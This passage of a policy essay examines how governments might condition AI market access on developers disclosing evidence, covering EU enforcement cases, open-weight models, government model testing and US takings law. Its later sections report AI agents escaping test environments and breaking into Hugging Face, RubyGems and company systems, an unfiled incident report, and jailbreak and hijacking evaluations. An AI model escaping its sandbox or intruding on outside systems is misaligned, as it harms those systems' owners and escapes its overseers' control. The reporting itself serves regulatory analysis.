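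Comparing Britain with the EU helps test the inequality. Britain is the smaller market, so V alone would predict more delays there, but Britain had fewer. The two have broadly similar data protection laws. The study attributes the gap to more aggressive enforcement in the EU, and to regulators there taking longer to explain how the law applies to training and using language models. This uncertainty raises both D and L, and seems to have outweighed the EU's larger market.

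**ChatGPT in Italy.** On 30 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. It objected that OpenAI had not told people how it used their data, had shown no legal basis for training on it and did not check users' ages. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy, and the authority then listed the changes it wanted. OpenAI published more about its use of data, let people object to that use and added an age check, and the service returned on 28 April. The dispute was mainly about privacy rights, and most of the information OpenAI had to provide was for the public.

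OpenAI then earned very little in Italy. When the authority fined the company €15 million in December 2024, OpenAI complained that this was nearly 20 times its Italian revenue in the period concerned, which implies sales of less than €1 million. Those sales alone would hardly have justified the changes, but OpenAI could expect to earn much more in Italy later, and the other EU countries apply the same data protection law. V should therefore include future profits, and profits in other countries that might follow the first country's example.

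**DeepSeek in Italy and South Korea.** In January 2025 the same Italian authority asked DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, what personal data its chatbot collected, where it stored them and how it used them in training. DeepSeek refused to answer, saying that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The authority ordered a block two days after its request.

South Korea's privacy regulator made similar inquiries, with a different result. DeepSeek appointed a local representative, admitted that it had partly neglected Korean law and suspended new downloads in February. The regulator found that the company had sent users' data abroad without their consent. DeepSeek changed its privacy policy, and downloads resumed in late April.

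Italy and South Korea have similar populations, and DeepSeek's chatbot was free in both, so immediate profit cannot explain why DeepSeek responded differently in the two countries. DeepSeek may have feared that accepting European law in Italy would expose it to claims in every EU country. It may also have learned from the Italian block before it dealt with South Korea. The Brussels think tank CEPS (2026) counts investigations in 13 jurisdictions after DeepSeek's launch and concludes that enforcement is very difficult when a developer is outside a regulator's reach.

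Meta had the highest rate of delays and non-releases in the Centre's study, at about 26% of its releases in the EU and 15% in the UK. In June 2024 it postponed AI products in Europe after the Irish Data Protection Commission raised concerns about its plan to train on public Facebook and Instagram posts. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2024), Meta explicitly linked the delay to data protection law and said the regulator's requests had hindered training. A month later, Meta said it would not offer its upcoming multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, in the EU. Its licence terms also excluded companies based there.

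The rule at issue limited what Meta could train on. No regulator had made the sale of those models depend on a safety filing. Apple blamed its delays in the same year on a different rule, the Digital Markets Act, which requires the largest platforms to work with competitors' products.

The clearest case of a duty to file delaying a launch is Grok 4.5, released in July 2026. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had trained the model alongside Cursor, a coding tool it had recently acquired. At launch, developers in the EU could not access Grok 4.5 through the company's products or API (cloudmagazin, 2026). In the Cursor support forum thread *Grok 4.5 Not showing in Models on 3.10.20*, a reply apparently from staff blamed notification requirements under the AI Act.

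Those requirements do not oblige a developer to wait for an answer, so SpaceXAI either was not ready to file or chose to be cautious. It then complied. Maynard, in *What Grok 4.5's New EU Disclosure Adds to the Training-Data Record*, describes the company's first training-data summary under the Act, which covers Grok 4.5. In a later filing, SpaceXAI (2026) reported placing the next version, Grok 4.6, on the EU market on 12 August, five weeks after Grok 4.5 launched elsewhere. The EU lost a few weeks' access to one model and got a document the company had not previously produced.

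Anthropic's withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 affected far more customers than any of these cases, but it followed a US order, not a foreign demand for evidence. The order required a licence for access by any foreign person, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). OpenAI's limited first release of GPT-5.6 also left out Europe, according to Digital Journal's *OpenAI restricts limited release of new model to US only* (2026). The Centre's study suggests that American national security concerns may now limit Europe's access more than European regulation does.

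No developer in these cases permanently left a large, profitable market to avoid giving evidence to a regulator. But few governments have yet demanded the most sensitive kinds of evidence, such as access to a model's internal workings, so the cases show more about D and C than about L.

Companies also have a reason to exaggerate their willingness to leave. In May 2023 Sam Altman said OpenAI might stop operating in the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act, then said two days later that it had no plans to leave. CEPA, a Washington think tank, found that many European policymakers think US companies delay products to make a political point and undermine the rules, while the companies insist they are only being careful. A single delay could have both motives. Officials can learn more from what a company does once the rule is clear than from what it threatens while legislators are negotiating.

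### Staying in the market but handing over little

A developer does not have to choose between full compliance and exit. It can stay and file as little as possible, which avoids most of C and L. Whether this pays depends on the penalty. If F is the fine for a poor filing and p is the probability that the regulator imposes it, then a full filing is the better choice only when

p × F > the extra C and L of a full filing

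Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a full filing costs €5 million more to prepare and adds €50 million to L, and that the fine would be €600 million. At a 5% chance of a fine, the expected penalty is €30 million, so the developer files the minimum. At 10%, it is €60 million, so the developer files in full. The size of the market keeps the developer from leaving, but regulators need competent enforcement to get a useful filing.

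Europe's experience with data protection shows how slowly p can rise. Siegmann and Anderljung report an estimated 91 fines in the first year of the EU's data protection regulation and 990 fines and penalties by the end of 2021. They also quote a 2021 finding that 98% of the major cases referred to Ireland, where many large technology companies have their European headquarters, were still unresolved.

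Developers' early filings under the AI Act suggest that they expected little checking. When enforcement began in August 2026, developers had published 39 of the required summaries of training data and another 20 were missing, according to *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* by AIAL, a research group in Dublin. AIAL also found obvious gaps in the published summaries. Most developers said they had used Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, but didn't specify which version. No developer named the websites its own software had collected, although the official form has a question about them.

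Some of the vagueness comes from the form, so a regulator that wants precise answers has to ask more precise questions. SpaceXAI reported more than 10 trillion tokens (fragments of words) of text for Grok 4.6 because that is the highest of the form's three ranges. Maynard observes that such ranges often put very different models in the same group, though the questions about sources reveal differences between developers.

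Developers can also reduce how much evidence they must disclose by changing how they release a model. In October 2026, Meta launched Muse Wonder without saying whether it would publish the model's weights, a decision that affects how much documentation the EU can require (Constantin, 2026, *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier*).

Launching late or in part is another compromise. Anthropic brought the web version of Claude 3 Opus to the EU 71 days after its US launch, but gave European software developers access on the same day as Americans. Meta's chatbot reached the EU late, in March 2025, and could only answer in text. OpenAI extended its advanced voice feature to the EU in October 2024, about a month after most other countries. In these cases, the company keeps part of V while it works out what the law requires.

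A partial launch also loses the company fewer customers than official availability suggests. Fortune (2025) reported that Europeans used VPNs, which hide a user's location, to reach products that companies had withheld, and that guides to getting Sora, OpenAI's video generator, had spread online. Some of the customers who seemed lost were still using the product, but without the protection of any European filing.

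### How a divided market changes the choice

American and Chinese developers sell very little in each other's home markets. OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT in mainland China and cut off access to its programming interface there in July 2024. In September 2025, Anthropic began refusing service to companies with majority owners in China, wherever the companies are based. In the other direction, many US government bodies have banned DeepSeek's app from official devices.

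Making market access depend on disclosure therefore barely works between the two countries that produce most leading models. If an American developer earns nothing in China, V is zero, and Beijing cannot get evidence by threatening to exclude it. Washington can't get much from most Chinese developers this way either. The Brussels effect is also weaker where companies already make separate products, which is why Siegmann and Anderljung expected China's rules to have little influence on products abroad.

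The split may help everyone else a little. A developer short of computing capacity can respond to a European demand for evidence by leaving and selling that capacity elsewhere, so it loses less than its European profits. Leaving becomes less attractive when the developer has fewer other large markets. An American company already shut out of China has fewer places to make up for losing Europe, and a Chinese company that wants to grow abroad has to do so mainly outside the United States.

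#### Rival suppliers

Competition affects whether a developer believes the threat of exclusion. A company might refuse to file and bet that officials will back down because their own citizens want the product. If q is the probability that officials really would exclude it, refusing is worth (1 − q) × V on average. Complying is better when

q × V > D + C + L

In the invented large market, q × 2,000 must exceed 570, so the developer complies only if it thinks the chance of exclusion is above 28.5%. If it can launch on the day it files, D is zero and the threshold falls to 3.5%. A large market can therefore get evidence with quite a weak threat if it does not also require a long wait. No threat is enough for the small market, because complying costs more than V.

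Rival suppliers raise q. A country with only one source of advanced AI would hurt itself badly by excluding that developer, which the developer knows. A country that could switch to another American company, a Chinese one or France's Mistral would lose much less. Competition also makes exclusion worse for the developer, since customers who move to a rival may not come back.

This gives regulators more leverage only if the rival also hands over its evidence. CEPS warns that Chinese models are catching up in capability, while their safety measures appear less robust and their developers are harder for Western regulators to reach. If Europe excluded an American developer that had answered half of regulators' questions, and customers moved to a Chinese model whose developer answered none, European officials would know less than before.

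#### Launching elsewhere first

Google's AI Overviews, the generated answers that appear above search results, began in the United States in May 2024. By the time CEPA wrote about the feature, Google was extending it to more than 100 countries, but not to Europe. A developer that launches elsewhere first can earn revenue there while European officials review its evidence. It can lose no more than its European profits from the delay, so waiting and complying is easier than it would be if one regulator could delay the launch worldwide.

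The assessor can learn from incidents in the countries where the model launched first, but it loses the chance to see the evidence before anyone uses the model. If the main concern is a harm that crosses borders, such as a cyberattack, a review that starts after an American launch comes too late to prevent it.

#### Trade threats

The US government can retaliate against countries that make demands of American companies. In February 2025 President Trump signed a memorandum directing officials to consider tariffs against countries whose digital taxes, fines or regulations treated American companies unfairly. That August he threatened to impose further tariffs on countries with such rules and to restrict chip exports to them. In December, after the European Commission fined Musk's social network X, the US Trade Representative warned of fees or restrictions on European service companies and named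 Mistral among the possible targets.

Such threats lower q, because a developer that expects its government to defend it is less likely to believe it will lose the market. They have worked on Canada, a smaller economy, which dropped its digital services tax in June 2025, two days after Trump broke off trade talks over it. A tax is easier to give up than a safety rule, but a government as dependent on American trade as Canada's would have reason to hesitate before imposing either.

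The EU has so far continued to enforce its rules. In January 2026 it opened an investigation into X over sexual deepfakes made with Grok, even though this risked more criticism from the White House, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s X Probed by EU Over Grok’s Spread of Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). In August the AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information, but these are a mild use of its powers. The threat of exclusion matters most for leading American models, but Washington would have much more reason to retaliate if the Commission took one off the market, so the EU's resolve is least certain in those cases.

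#### When the home government objects

Washington can pressure the foreign government with trade threats, but it can also act directly on the developer, which may weaken market access as a lever more than anything else. Under an order like the one Anthropic received in June, a developer would need an American licence to give a European assessor access to the model. Washington may also object less formally, as in the reported request, described earlier, to keep new models from the UK AI Security Institute.

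Punishment at home belongs in the inequality's L term, and it can cost the developer far more than a leak. Suppose that handing evidence to a foreign assessor carries a 5% chance of an order that would cost the developer €30 billion worldwide. That adds €1,500 million to L and turns the large market's surplus of €1,430 million into a loss of €70 million. No country outside the United States has a market that is certain to be big enough to outweigh such a risk.

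The restrictions on Fable 5 ended on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Anthropic had therefore made commitments to its own government to regain the right to sell abroad. ACS, Australia's professional body for computing, reported that Australians got Fable back but not Mythos, and that the US commerce secretary had reserved the right to impose the licence requirement again. Even a very secure and undemanding Australian review would not have changed either decision.

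## Which models escape the demand?

The threat of losing market access works only on developers that want to sell in the country demanding evidence. Some developers publish a model's trained parameters, or weights, for anyone to download, and may have few sales to lose. Others keep a model for their own staff or supply it to a few partners abroad. The threat has little effect on these developers, even though their models may still harm people in the country.

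### Downloads without a seller

A company that sells access to a model usually runs it on its own computers, so it can cut off a country's customers as soon as a regulator tells it to. It loses that control if it releases the model's weights openly, because anyone with a copy can run, alter or share the model, and nobody can recall every copy. When DeepSeek suspended downloads of its app in South Korea in 2025, people there could still download the weights of its models.

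EU law counts a free download as market access. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a developer places a model on the market when it first uploads the weights to a public repository that serves the EU, even if it charges nothing. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them, so it could seek the withdrawal of an open model. Withdrawal would remove the official copy and probably deter businesses from using other copies, but those copies would still work.

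Open release also means that some evidence never exists. Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* for its Llama models explains that the company cannot see what people ask a downloaded model or how it answers. A company that runs a chatbot can search its records for misuse, but Meta has no such records for downloaded copies.

Governments can still put conditions on the businesses through which most users reach the weights. Hosting platforms such as Hugging Face can block downloads by location. Durner's *Multi-modal Llama EU availability* records a notice on the platform that Meta had disallowed EU access to a version of Llama 3.2 that handles images as well as text. But a determined user can hide their location or find a copy someone else uploaded. The EU's duties to provide evidence also don't apply to the platform, because the Commission holds the developer that uploads a model responsible for it.

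Cloud providers have more control over the largest models, which need expensive data-centre processors. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle all host Llama. If a rule allowed cloud providers to offer only models whose developers had filed evidence, many businesses would have no easy way to run other models. The rule would not stop anyone with enough hardware of their own, and it would do little about small models, some of which run on a phone.

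App stores can remove a chatbot, which affects the general public more than programmers. Public bodies can refuse to buy products built on a model that nobody has assessed. NIST, the US standards institute that houses CAISI, says CAISI has agreed to help evaluate AI that federal agencies buy through the General Services Administration. All these controls work best on people and companies that mean to obey the law. A criminal who already has the weights needs none of these businesses except perhaps a cloud provider.

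### The EU's open-source exemption

The AI Act exempts developers of some open models from part of its demand for evidence. They do not have to keep technical documentation for the authorities or write separate documentation for businesses that build on their models, and those outside the EU do not have to appoint a representative there. All of them must still adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data because, as the Commission points out, releasing a model's weights does not necessarily reveal much about that data.

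To qualify, the developer must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. Its licence must let anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model without paying. Many models that people call open source fail this test. A licence doesn't qualify if it bans commercial use, or if it requires businesses to get separate permission once they have a certain number of users, as Llama's licences do at 700 million monthly users. A developer also loses the exemption if it offers the model only on its own website and charges for access or shows advertisements there.

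The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk. The Commission can put a model in that class even if the model falls below the Act's computing threshold, provided it is as capable as the most advanced models. A developer may argue that its model is not dangerous enough to count, but cannot base that argument on safeguards it has added. This matters particularly for open models, because anyone with the weights can remove the safeguards.

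The most capable open models therefore escape because the demand is hard to enforce, not because of the exemption. On paper, their developers owe the AI Office the same evidence as OpenAI or Google do. But a Chinese company that gives its weights away may earn almost nothing in Europe and have no staff or property there. It has little to lose by ignoring a request, and the Commission would struggle to collect a fine.

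People who modify open models usually escape the demand too. The Commission treats someone who modifies a model as a new provider (the Act's word for the company responsible) only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its rough guide is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing power of the original training, and it accepts that few modifications are currently that large. Removing a model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests takes far less computing power, so whoever does it would probably fall below that threshold, although the result might be much more dangerous than the original.

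### When the developer excludes Europe

A developer can try to avoid the AI Act by refusing to let Europeans use its model. But suppose it supplies the model to another company outside the EU, which builds it into a product and sells that product in the EU. Under the Commission's guidelines, the model is then on the EU market too, and the original developer is normally responsible for it. However, if the developer has clearly and unequivocally excluded the EU, including products meant for sale there, the company that built the product becomes the provider and must meet the provider's duties. The law firm Freshfields reads the rule the same way.

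Llama 4's license shows how much depends on the wording of the exclusion. Meta does not license its multimodal Llama 4 models to individuals who live in the EU or companies with their main place of business there. But the restriction does not apply to users of products that contain the models, and Meta's FAQ confirms that a company based elsewhere may sell such products in the EU. An American company could even have employees in a European office work on them.

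Meta has therefore excluded European companies but not the European market. If an American company sold Europeans a product built on Llama 4, the European Commission could reasonably conclude that Meta was still the provider and had to disclose the evidence. Nobody has tested this in court. Meta might also have until August 2027 to comply, because the Commission's *General FAQ* gives developers that long for models they put on the market before August 2025.

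The news site IO+ suggests that Meta excluded Europeans because of the AI Act's requirements. Meta had earlier blamed data protection law when it withheld its multimodal models, so the motive is uncertain. Either way, European developers lost the right to build on the model, but European consumers could still use it through foreign products.

Tencent (2025) uses much broader terms for Hunyuan Image 3.0, an image generator. The licence does not apply in the EU, the United Kingdom or South Korea. A company that built the model into a product and sold it in the EU would probably become the provider, if the model is large enough to count as general-purpose. It would also be selling the product without a licence from Tencent.

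The company would then have to provide evidence that it does not have. It could test the model and report the results, but it could not describe the training data, explain Tencent's design choices or hand over Tencent's own tests, and Tencent would have no duty under the Act to help. The rule probably does more to discourage companies from using such models in Europe than to inform the AI Office about them. It still closes a loophole. Without it, a developer could exclude the EU in its licence while its model reached Europeans through somebody else's app.

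A licence does not remove a model's weights from the internet. The European Open Source AI Index's *Hunyuan* entry lists the weights of a Tencent text model from July 2025 as available through Hugging Face under one of the company's community licences.

### Testing without the developer's help

Open weights give an important advantage to assessors, who can test the model as often as they like without permission and without the developer being able to watch.

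CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers an open model from Z.ai, a Beijing company. The American evaluators downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran them on their own cloud servers, where Z.ai could not record the questions. They first reproduced Z.ai's published scores on a science test and a mathematics test to check that they had set the model up properly.

Z.ai had claimed that GLM-5.2's coding ability fell roughly between that of two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. CAISI then checked this claim with a private software test that the model could not have seen in training, and found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6. An assessor who had only Z.ai's own account would have overestimated the model.

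CAISI also obtained evidence on cyberattacks, safeguards and resistance to hijacking, for which Z.ai had published no results. In hijacking, an attacker hides instructions in material such as an email to take control of an AI agent. GLM-5.2 resisted every publicly known hijacking attack that CAISI tried. It refused most openly malicious requests about hacking, but it never refused in ten tasks that involved writing working attacks on software. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often, and in more detail, than the American models did.

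These results show the safeguards at their best, because CAISI tried to get round them only by changing its prompts, while anyone who runs the weights can remove them altogether. CAISI also warned that the model might behave differently on Z.ai's own service, which it did not test, so assessors still have to test a commercial product to know how it behaves.

Assessing a closed model requires the developer's cooperation. For the same comparison, CAISI used versions of American models that the public cannot get, with some safeguards switched off. If a developer refused to provide such a version, the assessor might measure only how often the model declined to answer.

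The British and American institutes faced a different problem with Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot launched on 16 July 2026, with the weights due by 27 July. The way Moonshot hosted the model limited which tests they could run, according to their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), first published on 23 July. In the tests they did run, Kimi K3 completed a simulated 32-step attack on a small company network in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying.

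Assessors can usually run the fullest tests on an open-weight model only after anyone can download it. Companies can still use the results to strengthen their defences, and governments can use them to decide against buying the model, but the results come too late to stop the release. Earlier testing is possible, as the Kimi K3 assessment appeared four days before the weights were due to be released. But Moonshot had no obligation to wait for the findings or change its plans in response.

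Some evidence stays with the developer even after it has published the weights.

| Evidence | What an assessor can find out from the weights | What only the developer can supply |
|---|---|---|
| Abilities | How well the model does on almost any test | Results for earlier or stronger versions that it never released |
| Safeguards | How easily a user can get round or remove them | Which other safeguards it tried and why it rejected them |
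| Training data | Traces of some texts that the model has memorised | The list of sources, and what the developer filtered out |
| Internal tests | Whether published scores are accurate | Bad results that it did not publish |
| Incident logs | Whether a known failure happens again | Failures during development and on its own service |

Outsiders can't tell whether a developer ran internal tests, or what they found, unless the developer discloses it. Z.ai said nothing about cyberattacks, so although CAISI could measure what GLM-5.2 was able to do, it could not tell whether Z.ai had never tested for that ability or had found it and released the model anyway. An assessor needs to know which, because a developer that did not test this model may not test the next one.

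Independent testing therefore supplies much of the evidence that a market-access condition would obtain about an open model's abilities, but almost none of the evidence about the company. It also requires the government to pay for processors and staff, whereas a disclosure rule puts much of the cost on the developer.

### How far behind are open models?

In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open model when it came out in June 2026. It matched OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released six months earlier, in overall ability and Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, in hacking. In April, CAISI had put another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, about eight months behind the leading American models, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

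Kimi K3 then overtook GLM-5.2 at hacking but remained well behind the strongest closed models. In a test of writing attacks on the software inside the Chrome browser, the most serious outcome was running code of the attacker's choosing on the target. The leading models did this in about half the tasks, while Kimi K3 never did. In December 2026, the best open models were still Chinese and some months behind.

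A gap of that size limits what reviewing closed models can achieve. Suppose a regulator finds that a new closed model is dangerously good at hacking and keeps it off the market. If open models are six months behind, attackers may be able to download a similar one about six months later. The delay is useful because defenders can fix their software in the meantime, but the regulator would need to repeat the process for each new ability.

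The gap also puts pressure on governments to restrict the open models themselves. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* describes how Kimi K3 revived that debate in Washington. National security officials worried about a cheap, capable model with few safeguards, while Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, argued that people should use excellent open models. If American companies were banned from using such models, the models' developers would lose some customers. The ban would give an assessor more evidence only if the developers could get it lifted by disclosing that evidence.

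### Harm during testing

A model can also cause harm before anyone sells or publishes it. In July 2026, an AI agent powered by two OpenAI models got out of a testing environment and broke into Hugging Face. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) described it as the first reported case of an AI agent carrying out an unexpected cyber operation by itself. The break-in happened shortly before the European Commission could begin enforcing its rules for such models.

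Anthropic disclosed similar break-ins, and in September Google said that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test. The model had found information online and guessed passwords, mistaking the companies for part of the exercise (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*).

The Commission had already begun asking developers about security. Its first round of questions included whether developers run their models in environments that the models cannot break out of, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). In October, it sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests about the incidents. Early that month, the Act's scientific panel discussed the incidents with Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the Euronews report, the experts were concerned that many incidents may go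 unreported. In at least one case, Soares writes, the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI did not submit a required report. That incident occurred in May, when OpenAI's models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software.

Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act applies when an AI agent escapes a test. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". He thought it was a stretch to say that an agent was in service because it had escaped a test, and said the law was not written with such escapes in mind.

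An anonymous Commission official agreed that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing, but argued that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face, which has customers in the EU. According to Euronews, the Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

The wording of the exemption supports Scannell. Article 2(8) of the EU AI Act excludes research, testing and development before a company puts a model on the market or into service. The Act's introductory recitals make clear that this covers work on future products as well as pure science. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also leaves out models that a developer is still using for research or prototyping.

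The Commission can point to other parts of the law. Developers of models with systemic risk must assess and reduce the risks throughout a model's lifecycle, which under the guidelines begins when its main training run starts. The Commission repeated this to Soares in September. The exemption in Article 2(8) also doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions. The Commission might argue that a test falls into this category once the agent reaches real companies, though a developer could reply that it never planned such a test.

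One way to reconcile these rules is to ask whether the model ever goes on sale in the EU. If a developer tests a model in July and launches it in September, the Commission can fairly ask how the developer managed the risks in July. If the developer abandons the model or keeps it for its own staff, the case for applying the Act is much weaker. This test would give a developer a reason to shelve a model after a serious incident, and perhaps use what it had learned to train another. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, made the related point to Soares that a company ordered to take a model off the market can answer that it has shut the model down and now uses a different one.

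The official's approach avoids this problem because it depends on the harm, not a later sale. It also gives the Commission authority only after a model has escaped and affected the EU. The Commission could ask what went wrong at Hugging Face, but could not use the same argument to inspect a developer's test environment beforehand.

The Commission may be able to get answers without settling the question. OpenAI and Anthropic both sell other models in the EU, and must manage the risks of those models and protect them from theft. An escape during testing is relevant to how well they do so. Stanciuc cites Bloomberg's sources as saying the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, despite the exemption. A developer with no products in Europe would be much harder to question on this basis.

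### Models for staff only

A developer may also use an unreleased model inside the company, for instance to write software or run experiments. The exemption for testing does not obviously cover such internal deployment.

Under the Commission's guidelines, a company's internal use of a model counts as placing it on the market if that use is "essential" to something the company supplies to customers, or if it affects people's rights in the EU. If OpenAI used an unreleased model to screen messages from European ChatGPT users, it would probably have to give the AI Office evidence about that model. If the model only helped engineers write some of ChatGPT's code, whether OpenAI had to provide evidence would depend on what "essential" means, which no court has decided.

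Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, argues for a broader reading, in which the Act could apply as soon as a company deploys an AI system, inside or outside the company, or when people in the EU use the system's output. The Act might then cover a developer that runs its model in California but shares the output with employees in Dublin.

Even on this reading, the Act would not reach every internal model. Article 2(6), as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, exempts models that a company develops and uses for the "sole purpose of scientific research and development". A developer could claim that a model which only helps to design better models qualifies. The Commission could answer that the company's purpose is to sell the results. This dispute matters because the use of AI to build more capable AI is one of the things assessors most want to know about.

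### Restricted releases

Developers sometimes supply a powerful model to selected customers without offering it to the public, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview in 2026. In CAISI's July comparison, Mythos Preview outperformed two models on general sale on the Chrome attack test, achieving 57% of the possible goals against 41% for GPT-5.5 and 38% for Opus 4.8.

Whether a restricted release falls under the AI Act depends on who the customers are. Supplying a single business in the EU can be enough to place a model on the market, even if that business runs the model on its own computers. A developer that chooses only partners outside the EU, as OpenAI did at first with GPT-5.6, can postpone most of its duties until it brings the model to the EU. Those duties also begin if one of the partners builds the model into something it sells to Europeans.

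Governments have had very unequal access to Mythos Preview. CAISI tested it with some safeguards off, so American officials could measure something close to its full abilities. The EU's AI Office struggled to get access before August. It can now demand access to models on the EU market, but that power may not cover a model supplied only in America. The United States does not need a market-access condition to learn about such a model, because it can deal with the developer at home. Other countries must rely on the developer's goodwill or on what American officials are willing to share.

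### Duties that begin before a sale

Several proposals would close these gaps by starting the duty to provide evidence earlier, for example at training. EU law already requires early notice of very large models, and the Commission's guidelines ask developers to estimate, before the main training run begins, how much computing power they will use. But the Commission's FAQ says the duty applies to models "to be placed on the EU market", so a company that trains a model purely for its own use could argue that it doesn't have to give notice. The Ada Lovelace Institute's proposal for notice of large training runs could cover such a model if the law made training itself trigger the duty.

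Another option is for the demand to start when a company uses a model internally, as California already does and Americans for Responsible Innovation has proposed. A law could also set rules for tests that might harm people outside the company. The MEP Brando Benifei told Soares that Europe needs to deter irresponsible companies with fines and clearer rules, without banning research. Pandit suggests restricting a model's internet access until its developer has fixed the safety problems.

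These duties would produce evidence when it is most useful, before a model has spread or escaped. But they are not conditions on market access, because a company that trains a model for its own staff is not making a sale that the government could block. The government has to enforce the duties with fines, court orders or inspections, which require authority over the company's offices, staff or data centres. California has that authority because several leading developers are based there, but a country that only buys AI usually does not.

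Such a country could still obtain evidence about models that are never sold by making it a condition of selling another model. To sell its public chatbot in the EU, for example, a developer might have to report on every advanced model it uses internally. The Commission's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic already come close to this. Developers would have to disclose some of their most valuable secrets, including what their next products can do, so only a government with a large market could expect them to comply. A company that gives away its weights and sells nothing in that market could ignore the demand.

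## What legal limits does such a demand meet?

A government may have authority over a developer and a market the developer wants to keep, but its demand must still be lawful. In the United States, the Constitution protects companies' property and speech, and a president who wants to license an industry generally needs authority from Congress. These limits bind only American governments, so OpenAI cannot cite them to refuse a question from the EU's AI Office. Many other countries have signed trade agreements that restrict what they can ask of foreign companies.

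### Trade secrets are property

The Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation. In Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto (1984), the U.S. Supreme Court held that this protection covers trade secrets where state law treats them as property. A trade secret is information that gives a company an advantage over competitors who lack it. The court also held that a company has no claim if it files its secrets with a regulator knowing that the law allows their disclosure.

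Monsanto had to register its pesticides with the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), and had spent more than $23.6 million producing the health, safety and environmental data it filed. Amendments passed in 1978 let the agency use a company's data when judging a competitor's application, and disclose much of the data to the public. Monsanto argued that both practices took its property. The court's ruling depended on what the law said when Monsanto filed the data.

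| When Monsanto filed | What the law said about secrecy | Would later use or disclosure be a taking? |
|---|---|---|
| Before 22 October 1972 | Nothing | No, because Monsanto had no promise to rely on |
| 22 October 1972 to 30 September 1978 | The EPA would protect data that it and the company both considered trade secrets | Yes, if it broke that promise and Monsanto did not receive adequate compensation |
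| From 1 October 1978 | Companies got ten years' exclusive use of data on new active ingredients, but the EPA could disclose most safety data | No, because Monsanto knew the terms |

For the last group, the court said that if Monsanto knew the conditions and they were rationally related to a legitimate government interest, voluntarily filing data in exchange for the economic advantages of registration could "hardly be called a taking". The court noted that Monsanto had continued to expand its research and file data after 1978. The company evidently thought access to the American market justified accepting the conditions.

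A taking is also lawful if the government pays for it. A lower court had barred the EPA from applying the 1978 rules, but the Supreme Court overturned that order because Monsanto could sue for compensation instead. An AI developer's training methods might be worth billions of dollars, so a government that broke a promise of secrecy could owe a very large amount in compensation.

A 1996 Massachusetts law required tobacco manufacturers to list the additives in each brand for state officials, in descending order of quantity. Officials could publish a list if they had a reasonable scientific basis for concluding that doing so "could reduce risks to public health". Competitors had tried and failed to copy one another's brands by chemical analysis, and the lists would have made copying much easier. In *Philip Morris Incorporated v. Reilly* (2002), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the First Circuit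 upheld an order blocking the requirement.

Judge Torruella, who wrote the lead opinion, weighed what the companies could reasonably have expected, how much they stood to lose and what kind of action the state was taking. Publication would have destroyed the secrets completely, while the state had to show only that publishing them might do some good. The companies had also sued before filing their lists, so they had not accepted the state's terms the way Monsanto had accepted the EPA's.

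A tobacco company could have kept its recipes secret by leaving Massachusetts, so the law was a condition on market access. Torruella held that having this choice did not make the law valid. Monsanto had received a registration and a period of exclusive use, whereas Massachusetts offered only permission to keep selling a legal product.

The judges disagreed about the reasoning, which makes the decision a less reliable guide. According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2004), Torruella and the dissenting judge used the same test but reached opposite results, while the third judge agreed with Torruella's result for different reasons.

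The U.S. Supreme Court later took a similar view of market access in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), a dispute about raisins. A federal programme required growers to give the government part of their crop in some years, including 47% one year and 30% the next, to keep the market stable. When the Horne family refused, officials fined them about $480,000 for the missing raisins and more than $200,000 for disobeying. The government argued that growers could avoid the rule by planting something else or selling their grapes for wine.

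The court rejected this argument, holding that selling produce is not a special benefit that the government can withhold until growers give up a constitutional right. It left Monsanto in place but distinguished raisins, which Chief Justice Roberts called "a healthy snack", from the dangerous chemicals in that case, where companies disclosed information about the dangers and received licences to sell the products.

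A developer will argue that its model is like the raisins in Horne, while a regulator will compare it to a pesticide. The regulator has the better argument if it wants evidence about pathogens or cyberattacks from a model that might help with either. Its argument is weaker if it wants the whole training recipe of a model that poses no unusual danger. A court might also treat a disclosure requirement less strictly than the seizure of physical goods in Horne, because a developer that files a document keeps its own copy and the document can remain secret.

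### How to write a rule that survives

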